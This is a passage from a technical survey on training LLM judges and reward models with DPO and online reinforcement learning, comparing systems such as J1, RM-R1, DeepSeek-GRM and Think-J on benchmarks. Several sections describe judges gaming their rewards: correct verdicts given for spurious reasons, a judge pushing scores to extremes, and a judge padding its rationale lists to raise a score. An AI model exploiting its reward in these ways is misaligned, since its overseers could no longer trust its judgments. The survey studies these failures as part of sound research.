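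RewardAgent had the same problem. The version built on Llama 3 8B could carry out the factuality check well, but its router often did not select the check when a question needed it. With the router choosing, this version scored 52.9% on JudgeBench, little better than guessing. When Peng and colleagues made it use the factuality check every time, accuracy rose to 73.1%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o mini under the same rule.

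## 2025: judges trained by online reinforcement learning

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from a simple reward. A program checked the final answer to each problem, and online training reinforced the reasoning that led to correct answers. A judge can be trained in the same way, by checking its verdict against a preference label instead of a known solution.

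STaR-DPO already sorted traces by the same check, but online training addresses the judge's current mistakes and can reinforce a useful behavior as soon as it appears. DeepSeek-GRM, J1, RM-R1 and URPO, all published between April and July 2025, train judges this way with GRPO.

### Criteria written by the judge

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM to judge any number of answers to a request. The model writes its own principles to suit the case, critiques each answer against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

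An early experiment suggested that the choice of principles matters. Gemma-2-27B, the model the researchers later trained, scored 59.1% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with selected ones. But to select them, the researchers used the test cases' labels, which a judge wouldn't have in practice, and kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the right scores.

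Training starts with rejection sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model, writes three traces per case. The developers discard traces with wrong scores, and drop a case as too easy if all three are right. They also add traces written with a hint about the best answer, although the critiques in these sometimes contain shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They train Gemma to imitate the resulting 186,000 traces, mixed with about a million general instruction examples.

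Liu and colleagues then trained the judge with GRPO on 237,000 preference cases, with four traces per case. A trace earned +1 if it gave the labelled best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise, so a tie counted as a mistake. They needed a large penalty for moving away from the reference model, the judge's starting point, because with a smaller one the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of case, such as ordinary chat.

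The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB, another benchmark for reward models. The first column uses greedy decoding, in which the judge always outputs the most probable next token.

| Training of Gemma-2-27B | Greedy trace | One sampled trace | Eight sampled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 66.1 | – | – |
| Imitation of right traces | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 |
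| GRPO without that imitation | 68.7 | – | – |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

Imitation and GRPO each add about 2.7 points alone and 3.8 together, so much of their benefit overlaps. With a single sampled trace, GRPO adds almost nothing to imitation. It helps mainly when the judge combines several traces, perhaps because their errors differ more and cancel out.

The method combines traces by adding up their scores. This voting also makes the scale finer, since two answers that both receive a 7 in one trace may total 55 and 58 after eight. Liu and colleagues then train a meta reward model, a scalar model that predicts whether a trace's scores agree with the label, and count only the traces it rates highest. With 32 traces, plain voting scored 71.0%, and voting with only the top-rated half scored 72.8%. GPT-4o scored 71.3%.

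A scalar model that Liu and colleagues built from the same Gemma model on compatible data averaged only 68.6%, but it did better on PPE's verifiable questions, scoring 66.7% compared with 63.2% for DeepSeek-GRM even with voting. They also report that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge matched a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter model on RewardBench. This comparison favours the smaller judge, because the larger model was trained to imitate only 50,000 traces and had no online training.

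Liu and colleagues write that earlier judges trained by offline reinforcement learning, including those of Mahan, Wu and Ye and their colleagues, and judges with tools, such as Themis and RewardAgent, "face challenges in efficiency" but could improve rewards at scale. They did not test this by training a judge with DPO or tools on their own data. DPO does not make a finished judge slower, since the compute needed for a verdict depends on the number and length of its traces. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-GRM is also far less efficient than a scalar model, which hinders its use in large online training runs. They propose adding tools later, for cases where the judge fails at calculation or pattern matching.

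### Verdicts that survive a change of order

In May 2025, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta published *J1*, which avoids human preference labels and reuses EvalPlanner's 22,000 synthetic pairs. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, without first training them to imitate traces.

J1 trains its judge on each pair of answers in both orders within the same batch. The basic reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A stricter version gives a reward only if the judge is correct in both orders, which penalises favouring a position. Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer 80% of the time. It is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 20% when it comes second, so its basic reward averages 0.5, the same as for a judge that picks either answer with equal probability. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent,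 the stricter reward averages 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the biased judge and 0.25 for the unbiased one.

With the stricter reward, 28.7% of the 8-billion-parameter judge's verdicts on PPE's verifiable questions changed with the order, down from 36.8%. The share of cases the judge got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%. The judge's main results match the version with the basic reward, so they do not include this improvement.

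The table gives those results in percent. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a case counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The R1-distilled models are Llama models trained to imitate 800,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | PPE, verifiable | PPE, human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
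| R1-distilled 8B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 30.5 | 40.9 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 | 48.3 | 59.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| R1-distilled 70B | 86.9 | 80.8 | 46.0 | 54.6 | 71.1 | 66.1 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Both sizes improved greatly on tests with a definite right answer. On human preferences, the larger judge gained only 0.4 points, as one would expect from training pairs that contain manufactured errors and no human opinions. J1 beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 only on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep, and part of it closely resembles the synthetic training pairs.

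One ablation suggests how much such scores vary by chance. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, changing the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1 should leave every advantage the same. In the ocean example, rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1 again give advantages of +0.58 and −1.73. Yet with this change, J1 8B rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench and fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on FollowBenchEval. Unless the implementation departs from standard GRPO, these differences are noise. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and FollowBenchEval 205, so a gap of a few points between judges on either test is weak evidence that one is better.

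Showing the judge one answer at a time also removes the effect of order. Pointwise J1 scores each answer from 0 to 10, and both traces earn a reward if the better answer gets the higher score, so the training data need no absolute scores. At 8 billion parameters, this judge was right on 53.8% of PPE's verifiable questions, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 43.9%. The pointwise judge gave equal scores in 9.4% of cases. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 58.5%, close to the pairwise judge's accuracy in a single order. Pointwise judging therefore makes the verdicts consistent without making the judge much better at identifying the better answer.

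Whitehouse and colleagues found that J1 writes evaluation criteria, compares answers with a reference answer it generates, and rechecks their correctness. Online training may have strengthened these behaviors, but it did not produce all of them, since the prompt asks for criteria, a comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer. The reasoning did not grow very long, with most pairwise versions settling at around 500 tokens.

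### What a judge needs before online training

In *RM-R1*, also from May 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) started with distillation. They had stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain why the preferred answer in each labelled pair was better, and trained Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 8,700 of these explanations. They then trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The judge first classifies the request. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem before comparing the answers with its solution. For a chat task, it writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion.

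Chen and colleagues' models averaged 73.9% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB at 7 billion parameters, 77.8% at 14 billion and 81.2% at 32 billion. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in their ablation of the largest model on RewardBench, although they argue that it is not enough on its own. The untrained model scored 85.8%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO, without distillation, raised this to 89.5%. Better prompts raised it to 90.8%, and adding distillation brought it to 91.4%.

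Distillation may matter more for stable training and the content of the reasoning. In a run with the 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training without distillation but rose smoothly with it. Chen and colleagues also compare two judgments of answers about sickle-cell symptoms. The judge without distillation praised one answer for its long, well-organised list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the largest weight and identified some listed symptoms, such as vision loss, as atypical of the disease.

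J1 shows that online training can work without distillation if the starting model already follows instructions. A model that has only been pretrained may not be enough. When researchers at the chip company Moore Threads applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B for their system URPO, training became unstable and performance collapsed. They succeeded with a version that had been trained further on reasoning data.

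### One model as judge and policy

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to answer and to judge, mixing three kinds of data in each batch. For mathematics and code, a program checks the model's answer. For preference data, the model scores several existing answers and earns a reward for ranking them correctly. For open-ended requests, the model writes eight answers, scores them itself, and uses those scores as rewards.

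The ranking reward is Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. If the model gives answer $i$ the score $s_i$, and $g_i$ is its value in the correct ranking, then for $N$ answers

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

Four answers form six pairs, so if the model orders five correctly and one wrongly, the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Unlike DeepSeek-GRM's reward, this reward gives partial credit for a nearly correct ranking.

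URPO adds the self-scored requests only after 100 training steps, once the model has had some practice at judging. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 44.8% on AlpacaEval and averaged 35.7% on mathematics tests, compared with 42.2% and 32.7% for a policy that learned from a separate generative reward model. Lu and colleagues also report that URPO scored 85.2% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the separate reward model.

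These figures come from different models. The RewardBench score belongs to a version that never trained on open-ended requests and scored only 31.4% on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues give no RewardBench score for the version that answered best, so they have not shown that one model excels at both answering and judging. A version trained without preference data scored just 62.4% on RewardBench. Like the drift in Meta-Rewarding, this suggests that a model cannot become a reliable judge from its own scores alone.

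### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The rewards in all four systems depend only on the scores or the verdict, and GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage. Suppose the judge prefers "Dolphin and shark" in one of the three correct traces in the ocean example because it is shorter, and in the other two because the user asked for two species. All three traces receive an advantage of +0.58, so the judge learns to prefer short answers as strongly as it learns to count species.

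The problem also occurs without online training. Ye and colleagues saw verdicts and rationales diverge in a judge trained with DPO. In 2026, two groups measured it in judges trained with verdict rewards. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) call it spurious correctness in *R-Align*. In their example, a user who froze during a presentation receives one sympathetic answer and one clinical lecture. The judge picks the sympathetic answer, but only because its bulleted list is easier to scan.

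They had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference rationale for each comparison, identify the facts that decide it, and check whether the judge had named those facts. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check. The table shows spurious correctness and ordinary accuracy, in percent, for Qwen3-14B before and after training. HelpSteer3 contains comparisons with written human reviews, and RewardBench 2 is a successor to RewardBench.

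| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | HelpSteer3: spurious | RewardBench 2: accuracy | RewardBench 2: spurious | PPE preference: accuracy | PPE preference: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| Reward for the verdict | 75.5 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 29.0 | 65.7 | 45.7 |
| Reward for verdict and rationale | 76.3 | 29.2 | 92.0 | 14.6 | 65.7 | 26.9 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. The effect was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter model, where spurious correctness rose slightly on two tests and fell slightly on HelpSteer3. The spurious correctness rate on HelpSteer3 was 32.9% for the RM-R1 judge built from Qwen2.5-32B and 50.7% for an RM-R1 judge of the same size built from an R1-distilled model.

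The absolute rates are less certain than the changes, because a reason that Gemini did not mention counts as spurious, even though two sound reviewers may prefer the same answer for different reasons. Gemini 3 Pro also has by far the best rate, 5.6% on HelpSteer3, probably in part because it is being compared with its own writing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), working with Alibaba's Qwen team, relied more on reasons written by people in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the written reviews in HelpSteer3 into checklists of three to seven specific points and measured how many of these points a judge found. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one point, so a vague complaint cannot count for several.

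One case asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100, which the human reviewer read as characters. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the labelled winner. According to the reviewer, the losing answer exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3's reasoning covered both faults and matched three of the four checklist points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini accepted the winner's heading, "Under 100 Characters", as evidence of its length and praised its emoji. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's agreement with human reasons was almost 50% lower. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points.

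Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that hides different goals by behaving well during training. Their data show superficial checking, not an intention to deceive.

### Rewards for the reasoning

Both groups changed the reward so that a correct verdict is no longer enough. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes the check against the reference. If the trace about length in the ocean example failed this check, the four rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, that trace's advantage would fall from +0.58 to −1, although Lai and colleagues used PPO.

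Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the reasons, so a wrong verdict still earns nothing. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and the score is their average precision:

$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{I}(k)$$

Here $|R_h|$ is the number of human points, $\mathbb{I}(k)$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P@k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. With four human points, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If its second and third reasons match instead, it scores about 0.29. The formula rewards a judge for listing matching reasons first, but extra reasons at the end of the list do not lower the score. Since Wang and colleagues did not limit the length of the list during training, a judge could raise its score by adding every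 plausible complaint.

Their judge reached 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 points higher than judges trained on verdicts alone. Agreement with human reasons had declined during verdict-only training, but the combined reward raised it from 25% to 37%. In both papers, the judges that gave better reasons were at least as accurate in their verdicts. However, a rationale that matches human reasons does not prove that those reasons determined the verdict.

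Both methods also require reference reasons, which people or a strong model must write for every training case. *Judging the Justification*, published in October 2026, presents DECERT, a method that checks without a reference whether a rationale is valid and whether it supports the verdict. DECERT then forms preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker rationale, even when both end with the same correct verdict, so cases that the judge always gets right can still improve its reasoning. The paper reports better results than strong generative judges across two model families, along with better rationales.

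## Offline and online training compared on the same data

The judges trained online in 2025 mostly scored higher than those trained offline in 2024, but they often started from better models and used different data and prompts. An experiment can isolate the effect of online training only if both methods start from the same model and use the same labelled cases. Researchers at Alibaba and Nanjing University came close to this in *Think-J*, published in May 2025, where they trained the same judge offline with DPO and online with GRPO.

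### One judge trained both ways

Both versions of the judge begin by imitating 707 traces. The researchers started with 10,000 labelled comparisons and kept those that an untrained judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. They then removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels, and had DeepSeek-R1 write a trace for each remaining comparison.

R1 reasons at length, then summarises its reasoning in a short explanation. In one case, a user asks for a three-word summary of a text about a budding photographer who hopes to make a career of taking creative photos. R1 spends several paragraphs comparing "Find creative photos" with "Pictures capture moments", then explains briefly that the first phrase keeps the idea of creativity. The researchers cut the long reasoning and trained the judge only on the explanation, a step they call trace clipping.

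The main training data are about 9,800 cases from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons. To get both a right and a wrong trace for every case, the researchers train a second model, the critic, on the same 707 traces. The critic's prompt includes the verdict its trace must support.

The critic argues for whichever answer the judge did not choose. Its trace becomes the rejected half of the pair if the judge's verdict matches the label, and the preferred half if it does not. In the ocean example, if the judge correctly chose "Dolphin and shark", the critic would praise the longer answer for its detail. This produces a pair for every case, including those where the judge never changes its verdict.

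Con-J used hints for the same purpose, but it generated both traces of a hinted pair with a hint. In Think-J, one trace always comes from the judge and the other from the critic. If the judge is right in 80% of cases, the critic writes the rejected trace in 80% of the pairs, so the judge could lower its loss a little by avoiding the critic's style. However, the two models learned from the same traces, which should keep their styles similar.

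The offline loss adds DPO and imitation of the preferred trace with equal weight, whereas Con-J gave imitation a weight of one-millionth. The online version uses GRPO with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_s R_{\text{strength}}$$

$R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. $R_{\text{format}}$ is −0.5 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{strength}}$ compares the label with the judge's estimate, on a scale from 1 to 3, of how much better the winner is. At the sizes in the table, $w_f = 1$ and $w_s = 0$ gave the best results, so those judges learned only from the verdict and format rewards.

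The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 68.8 | 77.4 |
| Imitation of the 707 R1 traces | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| Imitation of right traces on the main data | 74.8 | 79.8 |
| Offline, pairs sampled from the judge | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Offline, pairs made with the critic | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Online, GRPO | 84.1 | 85.3 |

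Online training beats offline training on pairs built with the critic, by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. Its lead grows to 2.9 and 3.6 points when the offline pairs are sampled from the judge, the recipe closest to STaR-DPO. The critic therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap for Llama and a little under half for Qwen without any online sampling, so part of offline training's deficit came from how developers built the pairs.

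Imitation again scored lowest of the trained versions. On the main data, it did no better than the judge trained only on R1's 707 traces, while DPO and GRPO both improved on that judge. So whether training used imitation or contrast mattered more here than whether it was offline or online. The imitation term was still useful alongside DPO, since removing it lowered Llama's score by 2.0 points and Qwen's by 0.8.

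### How firm the lead is

RewardBench has about 3,000 comparisons, so chance could move a score near 84% by roughly 0.7 points. Online training's 0.9-point lead with Llama is too small to mean much, but its lead with Qwen is more convincing. Online training helped Qwen most on hard chat, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 78.6%, and made no difference on reasoning, where the two versions scored 80.5% and 80.4%. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter judge that reached 79.8% on RM-Bench, up from 68.3%, but they report no offline counterpart, so it is unclear whether the online lead extends beyond RewardBench.

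Online training's lead also depends on its setup. Without the format penalty, Qwen's GRPO score fell to 81.6%, below the offline judge. With a weight of 0.5 on the strength score, it fell to 78.3%. In another variant, the judge scored each answer out of 100 and the reward depended on the gap between the scores. The judge learned to push its scores to the extremes, and accuracy dropped to 81.3% for Llama and 82.0% for Qwen, again below the offline results. Online training reinforces whatever earns reward, so a badly designed reward can lower accuracy by more than fresh traces raise it.

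The comparison also depends on the traces the model imitates first. When Llama started by imitating R1's full, unclipped reasoning, offline training reached 81.4% and online training 78.7%. With no imitation stage, online training again did better, at 80.8% against 79.1%. The researchers take the unclipped result as a sign that longer reasoning does not help a judge. The limit of 3,072 tokens on each online trace could also explain it, because a judge that has learned to reason at R1's length might be cut off before it gives a verdict. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

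The choice of algorithm can also change whether online or offline training scores higher. PPO, an online algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards, scored 73.2% with Llama, ten points below offline training. The preprint reports 79.8% for PPO with Qwen, but that row matches the result for imitating correct traces in every category, so it is probably a copying error. The preprint also reports identical Llama results in every category for GRPO and Reinforce++, two online algorithms that don't train a second model.

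The AAAI 2026 version of *Think-J* reports slightly different figures for Reinforce++, including an overall score of 84.0%, but keeps the suspicious PPO row. Its main tables omit the results for sampled pairs and unclipped traces. The evidence against PPO therefore comes from one Llama run, and the exception for unclipped traces appears only in the preprint.

The offline judge was also trained on some fresh traces. Its Llama version went through three rounds of iterative training, with accuracies of 83.2%, 82.5% and 83.2%, so refreshing the traces made no difference overall. On HH-RLHF, a different set of human preferences, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.4% and then 78.9%. The best Llama judge on that dataset scored 81.1%, presumably with online training, because it beat every reported offline round. If so, online training led by about two points on HH-RLHF.

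### A larger gap in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a much larger difference. It compares ways to train Qwen3-4B to choose the better of two stories written for the same prompt on Reddit. Before this training, the model agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time. STaR raised this to 60.7%, imitating traces from Qwen3-32B raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

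The experiment had no DPO version, and both alternatives to GRPO only imitate traces. Neither learns from wrong traces, which is what gave STaR-DPO its advantage over imitation in 2024. These figures therefore do not show that online training beats offline training in general by more than 18 points. The experiments on TIR-Judge, a judge that uses tools, also compared online training with rejection sampling.

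Another result from the same paper suggests that offline training can do much better than STaR did here. Raychev and colleagues also used ordinary supervised learning on the same labels to train judges that output only a verdict. These judges were less accurate than the GRPO judges at every size but far more accurate than untrained ones. They trained without newly generated reasoning traces, so a judge can learn a lot from the labels alone, even though imitating written reasoning failed.

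STaR may have failed because the judge's initial accuracy was so close to chance. If the judge can tell which story is better in 20% of cases and guesses in the rest, it gets 60% right, but two-thirds of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. STaR trains the judge on the reasoning behind correct verdicts, whether or not they were guesses.

GRPO faces the same problem at first, but its training data improve as the judge improves. As the judge guesses less, a right verdict becomes better evidence of good reasoning. Accuracy during a GRPO run is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. The judge gained about 5 points in the first 100 updates (59.7% to 64.5%) and about 11 in the last 100 (71.5% to 82.3%).

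The labels also came from a 32-billion-parameter judge, which was trained on readers' votes for the stories and decided which story in each pair was better. On held-out stories, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. The score of 83.2% therefore measures how well the small judge learned to reproduce one larger model's labels for one kind of writing. GRPO may have been particularly good at finding regularities in those labels, and human labels could be harder to predict.

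The GRPO reward also included a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders, but Raychev and colleagues note that it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct trace in a group, and GRPO's standardisation cancels this out, as it does J1's penalty for wrong verdicts. The gain must therefore come from the reward for the verdict.

### EvalPlanner against J1

J1 and EvalPlanner allow a comparison on more benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues reused EvalPlanner's 22,000 synthetic pairs, partly to compare online training with two rounds of DPO. The larger judges also start from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Saha and colleagues published EvalPlanner only at 70 billion parameters, so the smaller version in the J1 paper was added later, presumably trained from Llama 3.1 8B like the smaller J1 judge.

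The table gives EvalPlanner's accuracy in percent and J1's lead in points.

| Test | EvalPlanner 8B | J1's lead at 8B | EvalPlanner 70B | J1's lead at 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 83.0 | +2.7 | 93.8 | −0.5 |
| RM-Bench | 68.1 | +5.3 | 82.1 | +0.6 |
| JudgeBench | 30.2 | +11.8 | 56.6 | +3.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 45.3 | +3.0 | 65.4 | +3.9 |
| PPE, verifiable | 53.0 | +6.2 | 70.2 | +2.7 |
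| PPE, human preference | 55.5 | +4.8 | 65.6 | +0.7 |

At 70 billion parameters, the two methods perform similarly. J1 leads by about 12 comparisons on JudgeBench and about 8 on FollowBenchEval. Its 2.7-point lead on PPE's verifiable questions is more reliable because that test has 12,700 comparisons.

The RM-Bench figures may not be comparable. Saha and colleagues report that EvalPlanner gets 82.1% of comparisons right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues list the same 82.1% under a single random order, next to J1's 82.7%. If EvalPlanner was scored on both orders and J1 on only one, EvalPlanner's test was stricter and it was probably the better judge on RM-Bench.

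The gap is much wider at 8 billion parameters. Offline training raised the smaller model's accuracy by 13.5 points on RewardBench but lowered it by one or two points on JudgeBench and both halves of PPE. J1 improved on the untrained model in all six tests. The smaller EvalPlanner seems to have learned something that helps on RewardBench, which partly resembles the training pairs, but carries over poorly to other comparisons.

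However, swapping the order of the answers on PPE's verifiable questions changed 25.7% of the smaller EvalPlanner's verdicts, compared with 36.8% of J1's. When a judge has to be right in both orders, EvalPlanner scores 37.3% and J1 39.1%, which narrows J1's lead from 6.2 points to 1.8. The version of J1 with the stricter consistency reward leads EvalPlanner by 6.6 points.

Besides sampling at different times, the two methods use different prompts. EvalPlanner has to write a plan before it evaluates, while J1's main prompt only tells the judge to think. This difference probably matters little. When Whitehouse and colleagues prompted the small J1 to write a plan and then execute it, its scores rose or fell by no more than about two points.

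The structure of the training pairs is a more plausible cause. EvalPlanner's pairs don't directly show which plans work, whereas GRPO rewards the whole of a successful trace, including any plan. This difference may explain some of J1's lead, and an offline method that paired traces with different plans might gain the same benefit.

Whitehouse and colleagues picked their J1 models by RewardBench accuracy, while Saha and colleagues picked theirs using 300 held-out synthetic pairs. Selecting on RewardBench should favour J1 on that test, but it is the only test where the larger J1 model trails, so checkpoint selection doesn't explain J1's lead.

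### Why online training might win

The papers that examine the reasons most closely train policies, not judges. One of them, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), starts from an argument that online training should not help at all. Offline DPO, leaving out the reference model for simplicity, finds the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\big)$$

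where $y_i^+$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x_i$ and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. The usual online route first fits a reward model by maximising the same expression with $r(x,y)$ in place of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. It then trains the policy towards $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)}$.

Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same functions as the policy's log-probabilities. The best reward is then the log-probability of the best offline policy, and the second step returns that policy. Sampling new answers adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model was trained only on the original preferences.

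In practice, training on fresh samples still helped. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to compare their summaries with human ones. A 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of the comparisons after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO, which used fresh samples from the model itself. A reward model trained on the same preferences as the offline model ranked those samples. Both runs used the same loss and number of updates. A second pass over the offline data raised the offline model's win rate only to 52.2%. A 2.8-billion-parameter model won 54.9% after offline DPO and 60.8% after online DPO.

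The paper calls the second method online DPO, but as described, the model writes 25 summaries per prompt before training on them, which is closer to one round of iterative offline training.

The paper favors the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If so, a reward model has a simpler task than a policy and can learn it from fewer comparisons. Training the policy against that reward model restricts the search to policies that are best under some simple reward function, while offline DPO uses the same data to search a much larger space. The paper argues that neither the computational benefits of fresh sampling nor the wider range of data available to a reward model explains the whole gap.

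The argument changes when the model being trained is a judge. J1, Think-J and the creative-writing judge don't learn a reward model, since a program compares the verdict with the label. Checking a verdict this way is much easier than producing a sound judgment. But no learned rule narrows the search, and the check doesn't assess the reasoning behind the verdict.

The claim that sampling adds no information also applies less well to judges. The preference pairs used to train a policy are the original data, whereas the pairs of traces used to train a judge are only a sample of those a developer could generate and mark using the original labelled cases. Online training can use the same labels to mark any trace the judge generates, so it can extract more information from them than training on a fixed set of pairs can.

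Fresh traces also cover the judge's newest errors and any useful reasoning that it rarely produced at the start of training. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* questions whether online training teaches a policy to recover from its mistakes, because a language model cannot delete what it has written. However, a judge can still correct itself later in a long trace, and J1's traces include such rechecking.

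Lanchantin and colleagues provide the best evidence that fresh samples matter more than the choice of loss. Besides their mathematics experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on open-ended requests with scores from a fixed scalar reward model. Offline DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 27.3% to 53.2%. Fully online DPO reached 83.1%, and semi-online DPO, with a refresh every 10 updates, reached 81.6%. Online GRPO reached 75.2%.

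They also tested whether GRPO benefits from learning from every sampled answer, whereas DPO normally uses only two. On mathematics, training DPO on every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one made no substantial difference. This suggests that offline DPO falls behind because its samples are old, and that using only two of them does little harm.

The evidence on whether fresh samples help is less consistent for judges. EvalPlanner gained more from a second round with new traces than from using all its data in one round, but Think-J's extra rounds on HelpSteer2 added nothing. None of the judge comparisons above includes online DPO, so each changes both the loss and the age of the traces. Training judges with DPO while varying how often the traces are regenerated would separate the two effects.

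### What each method costs

Generating text is the most compute-intensive part of GRPO. With Think-J's settings, GRPO samples eight traces for each of about 9,800 cases and goes through the data up to ten times, which makes nearly 790,000 traces at most. The offline version needs about one trace from the judge and one from the critic per case, or roughly 20,000 in one round and 59,000 in three. By this count, GRPO generates up to about 13 times as many traces as three offline rounds and scores one or two points higher on RewardBench. The count leaves out the computation needed to train the offline version's critic, and Think-J does not report computing time.

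The number of traces sampled depends as much on the training recipe as on whether training is online. EvalPlanner, which trains offline, samples 40 traces for each of nearly 22,000 cases. That is about 870,000 in all, more than Think-J's online GRPO run. The creative-writing judge, also trained with GRPO, reached 82.3% with 38,400 traces (300 updates, 16 prompts per update and eight traces per prompt).

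The methods differ more clearly in when they generate those traces. In offline training, a developer can generate all the traces in parallel, on whatever hardware is available, and reuse them to test different losses or learning rates. An online run has to alternate between generation and training, and each new experiment needs new traces. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another 8 to generate answers. Each DPO update also needs only two texts per prompt, which take less memory than a GRPO group.

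Semi-online training keeps some of these savings because the sampling model doesn't change between refreshes, so it can generate responses for upcoming batches while training continues. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the speed-up to grow with the interval between refreshes, but they didn't measure it. Refreshing every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but made training on open-ended requests too unstable, perhaps because 32 updates already covered that smaller dataset once.

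Think-J's online run was not fully online by this standard. It sampled traces for 1,024 cases at a time and split them into four batches of 256, so it made about four updates before sampling new traces. A judge may not need new traces after every update, but nobody has yet shown how many updates it can go without them before accuracy suffers.

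## Late 2025 to 2026: judges trained by reinforcement learning to use tools

The judges in these comparisons wrote only text. Earlier judges, such as Themis and RewardAgent, used tools but did not learn from their own tool calls. With online training, a judge can learn which tool calls help, because it makes the calls during training and then receives a reward for its verdict.

In October 2025, researchers at Emory University and Google introduced TIR-Judge (tool-integrated reasoning), which writes and runs Python code while it judges. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. OpenReward, from the same month, applies online training to search.

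### A reward for clean checks

TIR-Judge works in a loop. It reasons about the case, writes a program, reads the output, and continues from there. If $x$ is the case and $s_k$ is the trace after step $k$,

$$(r_k, c_k) \sim J(x \oplus s_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = I(c_k), \qquad s_k = s_{k-1} \oplus r_k \oplus c_k \oplus o_k$$

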